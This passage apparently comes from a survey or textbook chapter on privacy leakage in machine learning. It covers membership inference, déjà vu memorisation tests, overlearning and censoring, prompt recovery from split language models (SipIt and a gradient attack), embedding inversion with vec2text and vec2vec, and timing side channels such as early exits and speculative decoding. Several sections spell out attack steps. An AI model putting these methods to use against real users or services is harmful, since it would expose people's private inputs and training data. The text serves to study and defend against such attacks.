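Bombari and Mondelli note that text can leak in the same way. A person's name does not determine their address, but a language model that has memorised the pair may give the correct address when prompted with "The address of" and the name. In the word counter from the first section, "my PIN is" plays the same role as the noise border, because the words do not determine the number but still retrieve it.

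### The pink background

*Stolen Memories* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2019) gives a well-known example of such a leak. Leino and Fredrikson trained a network to recognise people in *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, a public collection of photographs. One training photograph showed the former British prime minister Tony Blair against a distinctive pink background. They then used a technique that marks which parts of an image most influenced the network's answer. The face mattered most in three photographs of Blair that were not in the training data, but the pink background mattered most in the training photograph.

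The network's reliance on the background is evidence that it trained on this photograph. Someone who sees only the name "Tony Blair" in the output does not get this evidence, so Leino and Fredrikson designed their attack for a white-box attacker, who has the model's weights.

They explain the attack with a hypothetical example. Suppose every celebrity wears sunglasses in 10% of their photographs, so sunglasses don't help identify anyone. By chance, one celebrity wears them in 30% of their training photographs. The network may then treat sunglasses as evidence that a photograph shows that person, and a photograph of them in sunglasses is more likely to have been in the training data than one without.

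For a model with a single layer of weights, the attack has four steps:

1. Collect other records of the same kind and train a proxy model on them in the same way as the target.
2. For each possible label, subtract the proxy's weights from the target's. A large difference marks a feature that the target uses unusually heavily or lightly.
3. Multiply each feature of the record in question by the difference for that feature, and add up the results.
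4. Convert the total to a probability that the record was in the training data.

In the two-feature example, the target has weights $(1,1)$ and a proxy trained without record B has weights $(1,0)$. The difference is $(0,1)$, so record B scores 1 and record A scores 0. Leino and Fredrikson proved that subtracting the proxy's weights from the target's is close to the best possible attack if, within each label, each feature follows a bell curve and varies independently of the others.

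Networks with several layers are harder to compare because each develops its own internal features. Even with the same training data, the tenth number in a given layer may respond to sunglasses in one network and to hair in another. Leino and Fredrikson therefore kept the target's lower layers and trained only a new top on the proxy data, so that both models used the same internal features. They repeated this at each layer and combined the results, which worked much better than attacking any single layer.

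They tested the attack on equal numbers of members and non-members. On the face collection, the better of its two versions was right 61.9% of the time, against 59.7% for an earlier attack with shadow models and 58.2% for guessing that every correctly labelled photograph was a member. On MNIST's handwritten digits, the figures were 57.5%, 50.6% and 50.6% respectively. The digit network was only 1.1 percentage points less accurate on new digits than on its training data, so it leaked information despite barely overfitting by the usual measure.

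When the attack flagged only the records it was most confident about, at least 75% of the flagged images were members in every image collection. Half of the candidates were members, though. If only 1% were, a rate of 75% would fall to about 3%. The experiment is therefore better evidence that networks store such features than that an attacker could use them to identify particular people.

Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, made little difference to the attack in most cases.

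### A few marked images

The Blair case concerns a single photograph. Yang and colleagues measured how many images it takes to teach a network such a feature, which Leino and Fredrikson did not do. In three standard image collections with 50,000 or 60,000 training images each, they added a visible pattern to a few images from one class. For instance, they might put a small square in the corner of some MNIST zeros. They trained networks on the altered data and then added the same pattern to test images. Their spurious score is the share of test images for which the pattern raised the predicted probability of the chosen class by more than 0.1.

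When the pattern was strong random noise spread over the whole image, three marked images were enough to raise the score significantly in all six combinations of collection and class. A single marked image sometimes had a clear effect. Small patterns in one place were generally harder to learn. In one collection, training shifted the images at random, and the pattern with them, but the networks still learned it.

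The marked images were also easier to identify through membership inference than ordinary ones, especially when there were few of them. An attack such as LiRA needs the whole record, but here an outsider may need only the extraneous feature. The outsider could show the network several other people against a pink background and, if "Tony Blair" becomes more likely, infer that the training data included Blair against pink. This works only if the outsider already suspects which background to try.

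A developer who checks only accuracy would probably miss the problem. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images stayed between 87.6% and 89.3% in all the main experiments, regardless of how many training images the researchers had marked. When they added the pattern to test images from other classes, accuracy fell even for networks that had never trained on it, because the pattern itself interfered with classification. Accuracy on these images fell further once the number of marked training images passed a threshold somewhere between 10 and 100.

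Artificial patterns may be easier to learn than real scenery, so Yang and colleagues also used a collection of photographs sorted both by object and by setting, such as autumn, grass or water. They removed all photographs with one setting from the training data, then added back a few that showed a single kind of object. If the only autumn photographs in the training data show airplanes, the network may label a bear in autumn as an airplane. Adding back ten photographs, less than 0.02% of the training data, caused a significant number of these errors in five of nine trials. Real backgrounds can therefore have the same effect as strong artificial noise, but less reliably.

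Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, and random noise added to the training images both lowered the spurious score and improved accuracy on images with the pattern, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. Both had to be set to a suitable strength, and neither removed the effect completely. Gradient clipping, which limits how far one record can shift the weights in a training step, helped only when it also reduced accuracy. Two methods for deleting the marked images' influence from a trained network did not work, and changing the network's design or the training algorithm did not solve the problem either.

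Correcting a network's predictions may still leave the extraneous features inside it. *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (2025) examined real datasets in which spurious correlations are common, and found that the groups of records with these correlations were significantly more exposed to membership inference than other groups. It also found that networks trained with robust methods, which aim to make a network equally accurate across groups, learned essentially the same features as ordinary ones.

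### Guessing the object from its background

An extraneous feature can also reveal the content of a training record. The clearest evidence comes from self-supervised learning, which trains a network on images without labels. Many of these methods take two random crops of the same photograph and adjust the weights so that the network gives both crops similar representations. If one crop contains a swan and the other only water, the network learns to represent that patch of water similarly to that swan.

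This is useful when the association is general, because water often does go with waterbirds. Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023), in *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, asked whether networks also memorise associations that hold in only one photograph. They called this déjà vu memorisation. Their test uses ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and separates memory from general correlation by comparing two models:

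1. Divide the photographs into three sets. Train a target model on set A and a reference model on set B, and keep set X as public data.
2. Take a photograph from set A and cut out the largest piece of background that does not overlap the labelled object.
3. Use the target model to turn this piece into an embedding, and find the photographs in set X with the most similar embeddings.
4. Guess that the hidden object has the label most common among those photographs.
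5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the reference model.

The reference model never trained on the photograph, so it can identify the subject only through general correlation or luck. For example, if a piece of background shows concrete, both models may correctly guess a dam. When the background in another photograph of a dam showed only water, the reference model placed it near sea turtles and submarines, while the target model placed it near dams.

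For VICReg, one of the self-supervised methods, the target model identified the hidden object with nearly 95% accuracy on the 1% of photographs where its guesses were most confident. An attacker can pick out these most exposed images without knowing the answers, because confidence is measured by how much the similar photographs agree.

To measure the effect over more photographs, the researchers took the fifth of guesses each model was most confident in and subtracted the reference model's accuracy from the target's. This difference, which they call the déjà vu score, was above 30 percentage points for VICReg and another method, Barlow Twins. It was 10.0 for SimCLR, 8.9 for an ordinary classifier trained with labels and 8.0 for Byol. The researchers could not explain why the score varied so much between training methods.

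With VICReg, for more than 15% of the training photographs, the target model predicted the label correctly and the reference model did not. The reverse was true for up to 5%, so luck can explain some of the target model's correct predictions. Subtracting this 5% leaves at least 10% of the training set as memorised.

Some of the recovered details were more specific than any label. ImageNet has a single category for badgers, but the target model retrieved European badgers from the public set for photographs of European badgers and American badgers for photographs of American ones, even though the pieces of background contained no sign of a badger.

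Developers often check for overfitting by training a simple classifier on a network's representations and comparing its accuracy on training and test images. This check did not reveal the problem. As VICReg's training increased from 250 to 1,000 passes through the data, the déjà vu score roughly tripled, while the accuracy gap changed by only a few points.

Stopping training earlier is one remedy. Changing one setting in VICReg's training objective also reduced the score a lot, with little loss of accuracy. Discarding the last few layers of a self-supervised network before using it, as many developers already do, lowered the score too, but Meehan and colleagues could still reconstruct some training images from the remaining layers. Fine-tuning the network on a labelled task lowered the score at first, but after 20 passes through the data it had risen almost to its original level.

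The test shows what the network has stored, but a practical attack would be more difficult because an attacker needs the exact pixels of part of a training photograph, which are much harder to get than the opening words of a document. The researchers acknowledge this and do not claim to measure the full privacy risk. They worry that a network could link a person's face to a place or activity, but they did not test this because they used a version of ImageNet with blurred faces.

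### From a caption to the rest of the picture

Vision-language models learn from captioned pictures, and training gives a picture and its caption similar embeddings. *Déjà vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models* (Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri, 2024) adapts the test to CLIP, a widely used model of this kind. Captions are easier for an attacker to guess than pixels, and they usually leave out much of what a picture shows.

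In one experiment, researchers used a target model to embed the caption of a training picture and found the public pictures with the closest embeddings. They then checked how many of the objects in those pictures also appeared in the training picture. They repeated the test with a reference model trained on different pictures. If the target model retrieves pictures with more of the right objects than the reference model does, it has probably retained details of the training picture that the caption leaves out.

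The main measure is the share of training pictures on which the target model's guesses about objects were more precise than the reference model's, minus the share on which they were less precise. Without memorisation, the result would be about zero. For models trained on 10 million pairs, it was 9.1%. It was lower for larger training sets, of up to 50 million pairs, but memorisation was uneven. For the ten pictures whose captions lay closest to a public picture, the target model's precision was more than 30 percentage points higher than the reference model's.

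Hiding a random 30% of each caption during training reduced the measure from 9.1% to 3.4%. The model's accuracy at recognising ImageNet objects without further training fell only from 25.2% to 24.1%. This was the best of the four remedies tested. A network trained on incomplete captions is less likely to link one exact wording to one picture.

### Disputes over what the test measures

The two-model test requires half of the training data for a second model, so it cannot be used on a finished model that was trained on all the data. *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently* (Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2025) replaces the second model with a much simpler one, such as a classifier trained only to guess the object from the background. If the finished model guesses correctly and the classifier does not, the photograph is counted as memorised. On average, the results were similar to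 those of the original test.

They found that published models memorised less than the same kinds of models trained on 300,000 images, and suggest that larger training sets are the reason. This fits Jayaraman and colleagues' results for captions and the theory of Bombari and Mondelli. Meehan and colleagues saw almost no change between 100,000 and 500,000 images, but that range is narrow compared with the training sets of published models. More data probably reduces this kind of memorisation on average, while leaving some images strongly exposed.

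Other researchers question whether the déjà vu test measures memorisation at all in some networks. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) compared the test with its own memorisation score. Masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, had much higher déjà vu scores than other self-supervised networks but lower scores on the paper's measure. The researchers suspect that filling in missing parts teaches a strong link between backgrounds and objects, which the déjà vu test then exploits. If so, a high déjà vu score could partly reflect how the network learned to complete pictures in general.

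*Captured by Captions* (2025) also criticises the caption test for looking only at objects, which misses other things a model might memorise, such as their arrangement or a visual pattern, and for not explaining why a model memorises some pictures and not others. Using its own measure, which compares the model's representations directly, the paper found that memorisation can be reduced without making the model less useful, whereas Jayaraman and colleagues had found a small loss of usefulness.

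The tests are least reliable for single images. Kokhlikyan and colleagues compared six reference models, some from the original test and some from their own. Any two of the models agreed on only about 40% of images about whether general correlation was enough to guess the object, although their overall accuracies were similar. A weak reference model may miss a correlation that a better one would find, and the test will then wrongly count the image as memorised. A developer can therefore use the test to compare training methods, but a photographer who wants to know whether a model memorised one picture may get different answers from different reference models.

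## What do a model's internal representations reveal about its input?

In the déjà vu tests, a network's representations revealed information about its training photographs. A representation can also reveal the model's current input, including details that the model's answer leaves out.

Suppose the last layer of a gender classifier turns each photograph into two numbers, and the final step adds them and compares the total with a threshold. One person's photograph gives (3, 1) and another's gives (1, 3). Both totals are 4, so both people get the same answer. An outsider can tell the photographs apart only by seeing the two numbers. On this pair, the classifier therefore passes the two-run test for noninterference if outsiders see only its output, but fails if they also see the representation.

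A model's internal representations become visible when one part of a system computes them and another part uses them. In split inference, also called model partitioning, a phone that cannot run a whole model runs the first few layers and sends the result to a server, which runs the rest. The user's photograph or message never leaves the phone in its original form. But the representation has no named fields, so an engineer cannot select which fields to send, as they could when writing such a program by hand.

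Search services also store a representation of every document, called an embedding, and answer a query by finding the embeddings closest to the query's own. According to *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026), the major vendors of such databases encrypt embeddings only on disk and in transit, leaving them readable in memory. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) describes how a leaked cache of intermediate results from a language-model service can also expose users' text.

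### Overlearning

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, studied what an attacker can learn from a representation when the model's own task is harmless. They call the problem overlearning, because a model trained for one task also comes to recognise things that the task does not need. Their attack has four steps:

1. Collect inputs of the same kind with the sensitive attribute labelled, such as photographs with names.
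2. Run each one through the part of the model that produces the representation.
3. Train a second model to predict the attribute from the representation.
4. Apply this attack model to the representation of the victim's input.

Researchers trained a gender classifier on 80% of 74,000 photographs of 500 people, and it correctly classified 98.77% of the rest. Its last layer before the output also revealed identity. An attack model using that layer named the right person 33.65% of the time, compared with 1.42% for always guessing the person with the most photographs. The attacker needed labelled photographs of the same 500 people, so the attack can identify only people on a list of known candidates.

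Identity and gender are not completely unrelated here, because each person in the collection has one gender, although Song and Shmatikov describe the sensitive attributes as statistically unrelated to the models' tasks. But an attacker who knew only the gender could guess the person correctly at most about 2.8% of the time, so nearly all of the 33.65% accuracy came from other details in the representation.

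In another experiment, an attack inferred race from a classifier trained to predict gender on a different collection of faces. It was right 62.18% of the time, against 42.52% for guessing the most common race. Song and Shmatikov then trained four more classifiers, each on faces of only one race, and the attack was still right between 60.81% and 61.99% of the time. The attack model, however, was trained on labelled faces of all the races.

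These results don't show how much of the ability comes from training. Even a network with random weights preserves much of the original image, and Song and Shmatikov did not report how well the attack works on one. A recent study of language models shows why such a comparison matters. Researchers had predicted users' age, gender, education and social class from a chatbot's representations with 94–98% accuracy and took this as evidence that the model forms a picture of its user. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that simple counts of words and letter sequences in the same conversations did about as well. This weakens the evidence that the model forms such a picture, but its representations still reveal these traits, as the text does.

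### Censoring a representation

Developers can try to remove a sensitive attribute from a representation while keeping the information the task needs. Song and Shmatikov call this censoring and tested two ways of doing it.

Adversarial training sets two networks against each other. A discriminator $D$ tries to predict the sensitive attribute $s$ from the representation $z$. The main model, made up of an encoder $E$ and a classifier $C$, tries to predict the task label $y$ while making the discriminator fail:

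$$\min_{E,C}\max_{D}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\log p(s\mid z)-\log p(y\mid z)\big].$$

The setting $\gamma$ fixes how much the model should care about hiding $s$.

The other method limits mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Picking one person out of 500 equally likely candidates takes about 9 bits, and a representation that narrows the list to two people supplies about 8 of them. Training then maximises

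$$I(z,y)-\beta I(z,x)-\lambda I(z,s).$$

The first term rewards information about the task label, the second penalises information about the input $x$ in general, and the third penalises information about the sensitive attribute. Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a large network, so developers optimise an approximation.

Song and Shmatikov also attacked censored representations. The attacker trains a separate, uncensored model to predict the sensitive attribute, then trains a small network to convert each censored representation into the one the uncensored model would produce for the same input. This de-censoring step cannot add information about the victim's photograph, so if it improves the attack, the censored representation still contained information that the first attack failed to use.

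### Does censoring fail?

Song and Shmatikov conclude that censoring cannot suppress what these representations capture, but their results are more mixed. The table shows how often each model did its task correctly and how often the attack found the sensitive attribute, before and after censoring by mutual information.

| Task and sensitive attribute | Task accuracy, before → after | Attack accuracy, before → after | After de-censoring | Guessing |
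|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender; which of 500 people | 98.77% → 97.66% | 33.65% → 10.61% | 16.40% | 1.42% |
| Gender; race | 90.38% → 88.15% | 62.18% → 53.30% | 54.31% | 42.52% |
| Indoor or outdoor; type of scene | 91.41% → 89.82% | 31.03% → 2.29% | 3.10% | 1.37% |
| Identity; whether two faces share a photo | 77.34% → 29.64% | 87.95% → 82.02% | not tested | 68.50% |

For the type of scene, censoring reduced the attack almost to guessing and lowered task accuracy by 1.6 points. For identity, it removed more than half of the leak, even after de-censoring, and lowered task accuracy by about one point, but the attack's accuracy of 16.40% was still more than eleven times the guessing rate. For the shared photographs, it ruined task accuracy and barely weakened the attack. Whether censoring works therefore depends on the task, and the claim that it can't work is too strong.

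Adversarial training was less effective in the gender classifier. It lowered identity inference only from 33.65% to 30.23%, and de-censoring raised it to 40.37%. The first attack's 33.65% therefore understates the uncensored model's leak, and the censored figures may be too low as well, because each shows only what one attack could find. Stronger censoring did not reliably help. With some settings the models stopped learning their task, and on faces and restaurant reviews a larger $\gamma$ made the sensitive attribute easier to infer.

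Later researchers have looked for guarantees against every attacker. Some methods provably stop any linear attack, meaning one that uses a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) points out that a nonlinear attack can still succeed. Suppose people with some illness have the representations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and people without it have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No weighted sum separates the groups, but multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for people with the illness and −1 for the others.

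*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) gradually removes an attribute from representations and measures how much less useful they become. Usefulness fell less in the better-organised representations of more capable models. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) proves that erasure is complete if what remains is statistically independent of the attribute and the original representation can be rebuilt perfectly from the remainder and the attribute together. A trained network can only approximate these conditions.

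All these methods need a list of attributes to remove, and Song and Shmatikov's also needed training examples of each. Their one-race classifiers could not have met that requirement, because the training data contained no examples of what to hide. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024) proves more generally that when the input leaves some doubt about the right label, any representation useful for the task must also leak something besides that label. The proof does not determine which attribute leaks, so it is compatible with the good result for scenes, but a developer who has hidden one attribute can't conclude that the rest are safe.

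### Why a stated purpose does not limit what a model has learned

Someone who has the model itself can also re-purpose it to predict a sensitive attribute. Song and Shmatikov did this by keeping the lower layers of their classifiers, attaching new upper layers and fine-tuning the result on between 2% and 10% as much data as the original training used. They compared each re-purposed model with one trained from scratch on the same small set.

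Re-purposing the gender classifier made the new face recogniser 7 to 15 percentage points more accurate than one trained from scratch. Re-purposing a model trained to guess Twitter users' ages gave a similar gain, 7 to 13 points, in recognising who had written a tweet. Song and Shmatikov write that re-purposing always helped, but for medical records it made the model slightly worse in three of five trials.

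Censoring only the upper layers did not prevent this leakage, because an attacker can build on a lower layer. Censoring the first layer of the gender classifier largely prevented it, but lowered task accuracy by 1.66 points in the mildest setting and 45 points in the strongest.

Song and Shmatikov suggest that the lower layers are so adaptable because they learn general features. Early in training, the lower layers of a gender classifier developed features very similar to those of a network trained separately to predict the sensitive attribute. More varied data also seemed to lead to more general features. With the same number of photographs, a gender classifier trained on 500 people moved further from its random starting weights than one trained on 50.

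European data protection law requires organisations to disclose their purpose in collecting data. In ordinary software, that purpose can correspond to particular fields and lines of code. A company can truthfully say that it trained a model only to predict gender, but the weights may still help somebody else recognise faces. Song and Shmatikov want regulators to control how people apply models, since nobody can list everything a model has learned. A stated purpose still binds the company, but it gives no protection once somebody else has the weights or representations.

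### Recovering a prompt from a split language model

With language models, an attacker may be able to recover the whole input. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, tested split inference in which the user's device runs the first five blocks of layers and the server has a copy of the whole model, including the device's part. Their attack uses gradients as training does, but it adjusts a guess at the input and leaves the weights alone:

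1. Start with a random list of numbers for each token of the prompt.
2. Run this guess through the first five blocks and compare the result with what the device sent.
3. Shift the guess in the direction that reduces the difference, and repeat 2,000 times.
4. Replace each list of numbers with the nearest real token.

On general questions and on patients' messages to doctors, the attack recovered more than 98% of the tokens for all six sizes of Qwen3, an open model. The lowest average for any model was about 92%. The attack took around seven minutes per prompt on a single graphics card for a model with eight billion weights.

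Adding weak noise to what the device sends did little to stop the attack, and noise strong enough to stop it made the model's answers useless. With the smallest Qwen3 model, the attack recovered 87% of the tokens in general questions at a noise variance of 0.1 and 3% at a variance of 1. Keeping more of the model on the device helped somewhat. In a test where the device also set half of the numbers to zero, recovery fell from 99% with two blocks on the device to 70% with seven.

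Fan and Wang had more success with perturbations designed to confuse this kind of reconstruction while changing the output as little as possible. In one example, the recovered prompt was gibberish and the answer remained sensible. But the answer still revealed the question, which was why some people enjoy horror films and others avoid them. In this form of split inference, the server generates every word of the reply, so its operator can read the reply even when the prompt is hidden.

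Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, offer a theoretical reason why such attacks can succeed. They proved that the usual kind of language model is almost certainly injective, meaning that different prompts always give different representations at the last token. For any two prompts, the weights that would make their representations identical form an infinitely thin set, like a line on a sheet of paper. Randomly chosen starting weights have no chance of falling exactly in that set, and gradient training doesn't push them into it. The researchers also compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with the same representation.

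The SipIt algorithm recovers a prompt from a language model's internal representations. The representation at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so SipIt can recover the tokens in order. It tries candidates for the first token until one produces the observed representation, then does the same for the second, and so on. It uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. SipIt recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. Trying candidates in random order took more than an hour.

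SipIt needs the model's weights and the representation at every position of a known layer. The proof implies that the representation at the last position alone determines the prompt, but the researchers have no efficient way to recover the prompt from it. SipIt tolerates errors in the representations that are less than half the distance to the nearest wrong candidate. The theorem covers internal representations, not the text a chatbot displays, which many different prompts could produce.

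Nikolaou and colleagues argue that companies should protect stored representations the way they protect prompts. They cite Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who holds that a model's weights are not personal data. They note that this reasoning concerns training data and does not extend to what a model computes from a user's message.

### Turning an embedding back into text

A stored embedding is harder to invert, because one list of perhaps 1,536 numbers represents a whole passage. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) recounts that early attacks recovered only an unordered set of words. vec2text, from *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), recovers sentences. One network makes a first guess at the text. The attacker embeds the guess, and a second network corrects it using the difference between its embedding and the stored one. The attacker repeats these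 two steps until the embeddings stop getting closer.

In the best setting, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. It did much worse on longer texts. Its BLEU score, which measures overlapping runs of words on a scale from 0 to 100, was 95.5 on questions of about 16 tokens and 14.5 on news passages of 128 tokens.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied the method to two commercial embedding services. They used texts of 60 to 80 characters and counted a recovery as exact if only capital letters or spacing differed:

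| Embedding model | Instructions about health | General instructions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base, an older open model | 14.8% | 11.1% |

The health texts were questions people might ask a chatbot, many with stock phrasing such as "What are the symptoms of", so the first column can't be used to predict results for clinical notes. Most failed recoveries were close to the original in meaning, but Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often the attack recovered names or numbers. They ran one attack with few correction steps, and a stronger one might recover more.

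The attacker must be able to query the embedding model. For vec2text, the attacker collects millions of texts with their embeddings and trains an inverter for about two days. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) removes the need to train a new inverter for each embedding model, and *ALGEN* (2025) works with only a few leaked examples.

### Embeddings from an unknown model

An attacker who steals a database of embeddings may not know which model produced it. Each model arranges its embeddings differently, so an inverter built for one is useless on another. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, which translates embeddings from an unknown model to a known one without any matching pairs. It relies on the fact that any good model places texts with similar meanings close together, so different models' embeddings have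 similar geometry. The translator is trained to produce embeddings that look like real ones from the known model, recover the original embedding after a round trip, and preserve distances between texts.

The attacker still needs to know the language of the texts and to have many embeddings. With 50,000 embeddings, the closest match to a translated embedding among 8,192 candidates was the right text 81% of the time, compared with 1% with 10,000 embeddings. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) replaces the elaborate training with a simpler linear translation.

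Jha and colleagues then ran an existing inversion method on the translations. For the best pair of models, it extracted some information from 80% of a sample of 50 corporate emails. That figure counts every output that a language model judged to reveal anything about the email, and the recovered text was rough. An email to John about trades came back as "future transactions may await John G". Such output can reveal a topic or a name, but it isn't enough to read the email.

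### What noise and encryption cost

The usual defence is to add a little random noise to every embedding. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per number badly disrupts vec2text and barely affects search. The attacker has to compare the noisy target embedding with the embedding of each guess, which is noisy too. For embeddings of 768 numbers, the noise added to each has a length of about 0.28, and the noise in the difference between two of them has a length of about 0.39.

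Wang and colleagues trained a network on only noisy embeddings to remove the noise before inversion. Their method scored about 2.5 times as high on BLEU as vec2text did under the same noise. More noise would make this attack harder, but *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) notes that search keeps working only if the noise is minimal.

Encryption gives firmer protection. Kermarrec, Randl and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Benchmark for Privacy-preserving Vector Search*, ran several schemes on the same machine over 8.8 million passages, each set to find 90% of the true closest matches:

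| Scheme | Queries per second | What the server still learns |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 48.65 | All embeddings and queries |
| SAP (scaling and noise) | 53.40 | Roughly which passages resemble each other |
| EMVP (encryption) | 12.01 | Which group of passages a query searches |
| BNTM (encryption that also detects false answers) | 1.09 | Which group of passages a query searches |

SAP appears to add no overhead, but Kermarrec and colleagues measured its speed with the noise set to zero, and more noise makes the search less accurate. A server that can guess the embedding model may also be able to label its clusters of similar passages with topics. EMVP is about four times slower than an unprotected search and sends 126 megabytes back to the user for each query. A fifth scheme, Tiptoe, hides even the group, but Kermarrec and colleagues estimate that it would need 46 seconds per query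 on this collection.

The pattern of document groups that queries access is a side channel. *Billion-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search under Fully Homomorphic Encryption on a Single GPU* (Isozaki, Bratina and Kim, 2026) describes a search in which the server never decrypts the query, and reports that an observer could still recover 72% of the links between neighbouring groups from this pattern. Adding decoy groups to each search cut the share recovered to about 2%, provided the same decoys always accompanied the same group. Fresh random decoys failed when someone repeated a query, because the real group appeared every time while the decoys changed.

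## How can response time and packet size reveal a text or a training record?

Encryption hides the content of a message, but anyone watching the network can still see when the message passes and how large it is. What they can learn from this depends partly on whether the model does more work for some inputs than for others.

A plain neural network does almost the same work for every input. A layer that turns 1,000 numbers into 500 performs 500,000 multiplications, whatever those numbers are. The encryption code that Kocher attacked performed an extra multiplication for some bits of the key, but a plain network has no such conditional step.

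Running large models this way takes a lot of computation, so engineers look for ways to reduce it. In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) distinguish two kinds of savings. Some methods, such as storing the weights with fewer digits, reduce the work in every calculation regardless of the input. Others save work only when the input is easy, so the running time depends on the content. Carlini and Nasr tested five methods of the second kind, and all five leaked information about users' messages.

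### Networks that stop early

Many inputs are easy enough that a network could answer correctly after only a few layers. A multi-exit network takes advantage of this by attaching small classifiers, called exits, at several depths. It stops at the first exit whose confidence passes a threshold:

```
for each layer:
    x := layer(x)
    if this layer has an exit and confidence(x) > 0.9 then return answer(x)
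```

The code shows that this loop's running time depends on the input, but it does not show which inputs will make the loop stop early, because that depends on the weights.

A multi-exit network tends to stop earlier on training records than on new ones, because models are usually more confident about examples they trained on. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Auditing Membership Leakages of Multi-Exit Networks*, used this for membership inference. They sent a network many inputs and sorted the response times into clusters. The number of clusters gave the number of exits, and each response's cluster showed which exit the network had used, almost without error.

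Li and colleagues then added this information to existing membership attacks, which already used the network's answers. On one network trained on small images, it raised the attack's success rate from 68.0% to 76.8%, where guessing would give 50%. The attacks also improved when the attacker did not know the network's design or have similar data.

Adding exits also made one network less vulnerable to an attack that did not use timing, because the multi-exit version overfitted less. The attack was right 54.1% of the time, compared with 71.2% for the same network without exits. These figures come from a different network than the 76.8%, so we cannot tell from them whether exits increase or reduce leakage overall. Li and colleagues report that their defence, TimeGuard, which delays some answers, removes the attacker's gain from timing and keeps the network efficient.

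An attacker may not need to see a network's answers. In *GATEBLEED*, Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) attacked networks running on recent Intel server processors, which contain a unit for multiplying matrices. The processor powers this unit down in stages when it is idle, and waking it can take up to 20,000 clock cycles. The attacker runs a program on the same processor core and times one multiplication. A fast multiplication means the victim's network used the unit recently, while a slow one means the network may have stopped early.

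The attack used this timing alone to identify 78% of the training records of a language-processing network, and it wrongly flagged 16% of other records. On a list like the one in the hospital example, with 1,000 members among 100,000 people, fewer than one in 20 of the people it flagged would be members. The attack is strong evidence that the hardware leaks, but it could not reliably identify individuals on such a list. Lenovo released a firmware update in June 2024 that blocks the most serious variants. Kalyanapu and colleagues estimate that switching the unit off whenever the processor changes programs would raise power consumption by 2–12%.

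### Early exits and users' inputs

Exit times can also reveal what a user has just submitted. Suppose half of the photographs sent to a service show aeroplanes and half show cats, and 90% of the aeroplanes but only 30% of the cats stop at the first exit. Three in four fast answers will then be for aeroplanes. *Weaponizing the Exit* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Akinsanya and Brennan (2024) showed that timing can leak an input's class, meaning the category it belongs to, and whether somebody has altered it to fool the network.

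Tian and colleagues studied a cloud company that deliberately increases this leak. The company supplies the network and the computers, but it cannot look inside the protected hardware that holds customers' photographs. It can still time each answer, so it trains the network to make photographs with some property, such as showing a white man, stop at one chosen exit.

The company does this by changing the training labels. An ordinary label gives the correct class 100% and trains the network to be confident, while a smoothed label gives that class less and trains the network to be unsure. At the chosen exit, photographs with the property get ordinary labels and the rest get smoothed ones. At earlier exits the company does the reverse, so that photographs with the property do not stop too soon. This changes the network's confidence but not the classes it predicts, so customers are unlikely to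 notice.

In one test, the network's official task was to recognise 50 people. White men appeared in 96% of the photographs that stopped at the chosen exit, and the attack identified 79% of all photographs of white men. Across ten properties, the average F1 score, which combines these two rates on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.73. The best attempts to infer the same properties from unmanipulated networks averaged 0.25, little better than guessing. Ordinary exits therefore seem to reveal little about properties unrelated to the task.

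The network's accuracy fell by at most 1.3 percentage points. The attack resembles Lampson's example of a service program that signals to its owner by varying its load on the machine, except that here the weights determine the signal. Randomising the exits or adding dummy calculations weakened the attack, but also removed some of the speed the exits provided.

### Guessing ahead

A language model normally runs once for every token it writes. Speculative decoding speeds this up with a small, fast model:

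1. The small model guesses the next few tokens, for example five.
2. The large model checks all five in one run, which is much faster than writing them one at a time.
3. The service keeps the guesses up to the first one that the large model rejects, replaces that one with the large model's own choice, and starts again.

Predictable text therefore arrives faster. A reply of 50 tokens takes about ten runs of the large model if it accepts every guess, and 50 if it rejects the first guess each time. The quality is the same either way, but somebody timing the packets can tell the difference.

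Carlini and Nasr timed three versions of GPT-4 on easy requests, such as counting to 100, and hard ones, such as writing a program. The June 2023 version was equally fast on both. A later preview version was about 10% faster on easy requests than on hard ones, and the April 2024 version was twice as fast. OpenAI had not said which method it used, but the timings showed that the amount of work now depended on the content.

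They then tested what someone who can watch a user's encrypted traffic, such as an internet provider, could learn. On ChatGPT's website, they could tell medical questions from programming questions about 80% of the time after one message. They also identified the language of a reply, out of ten possible languages, 48–49% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. These tests used packet sizes as well as timing.

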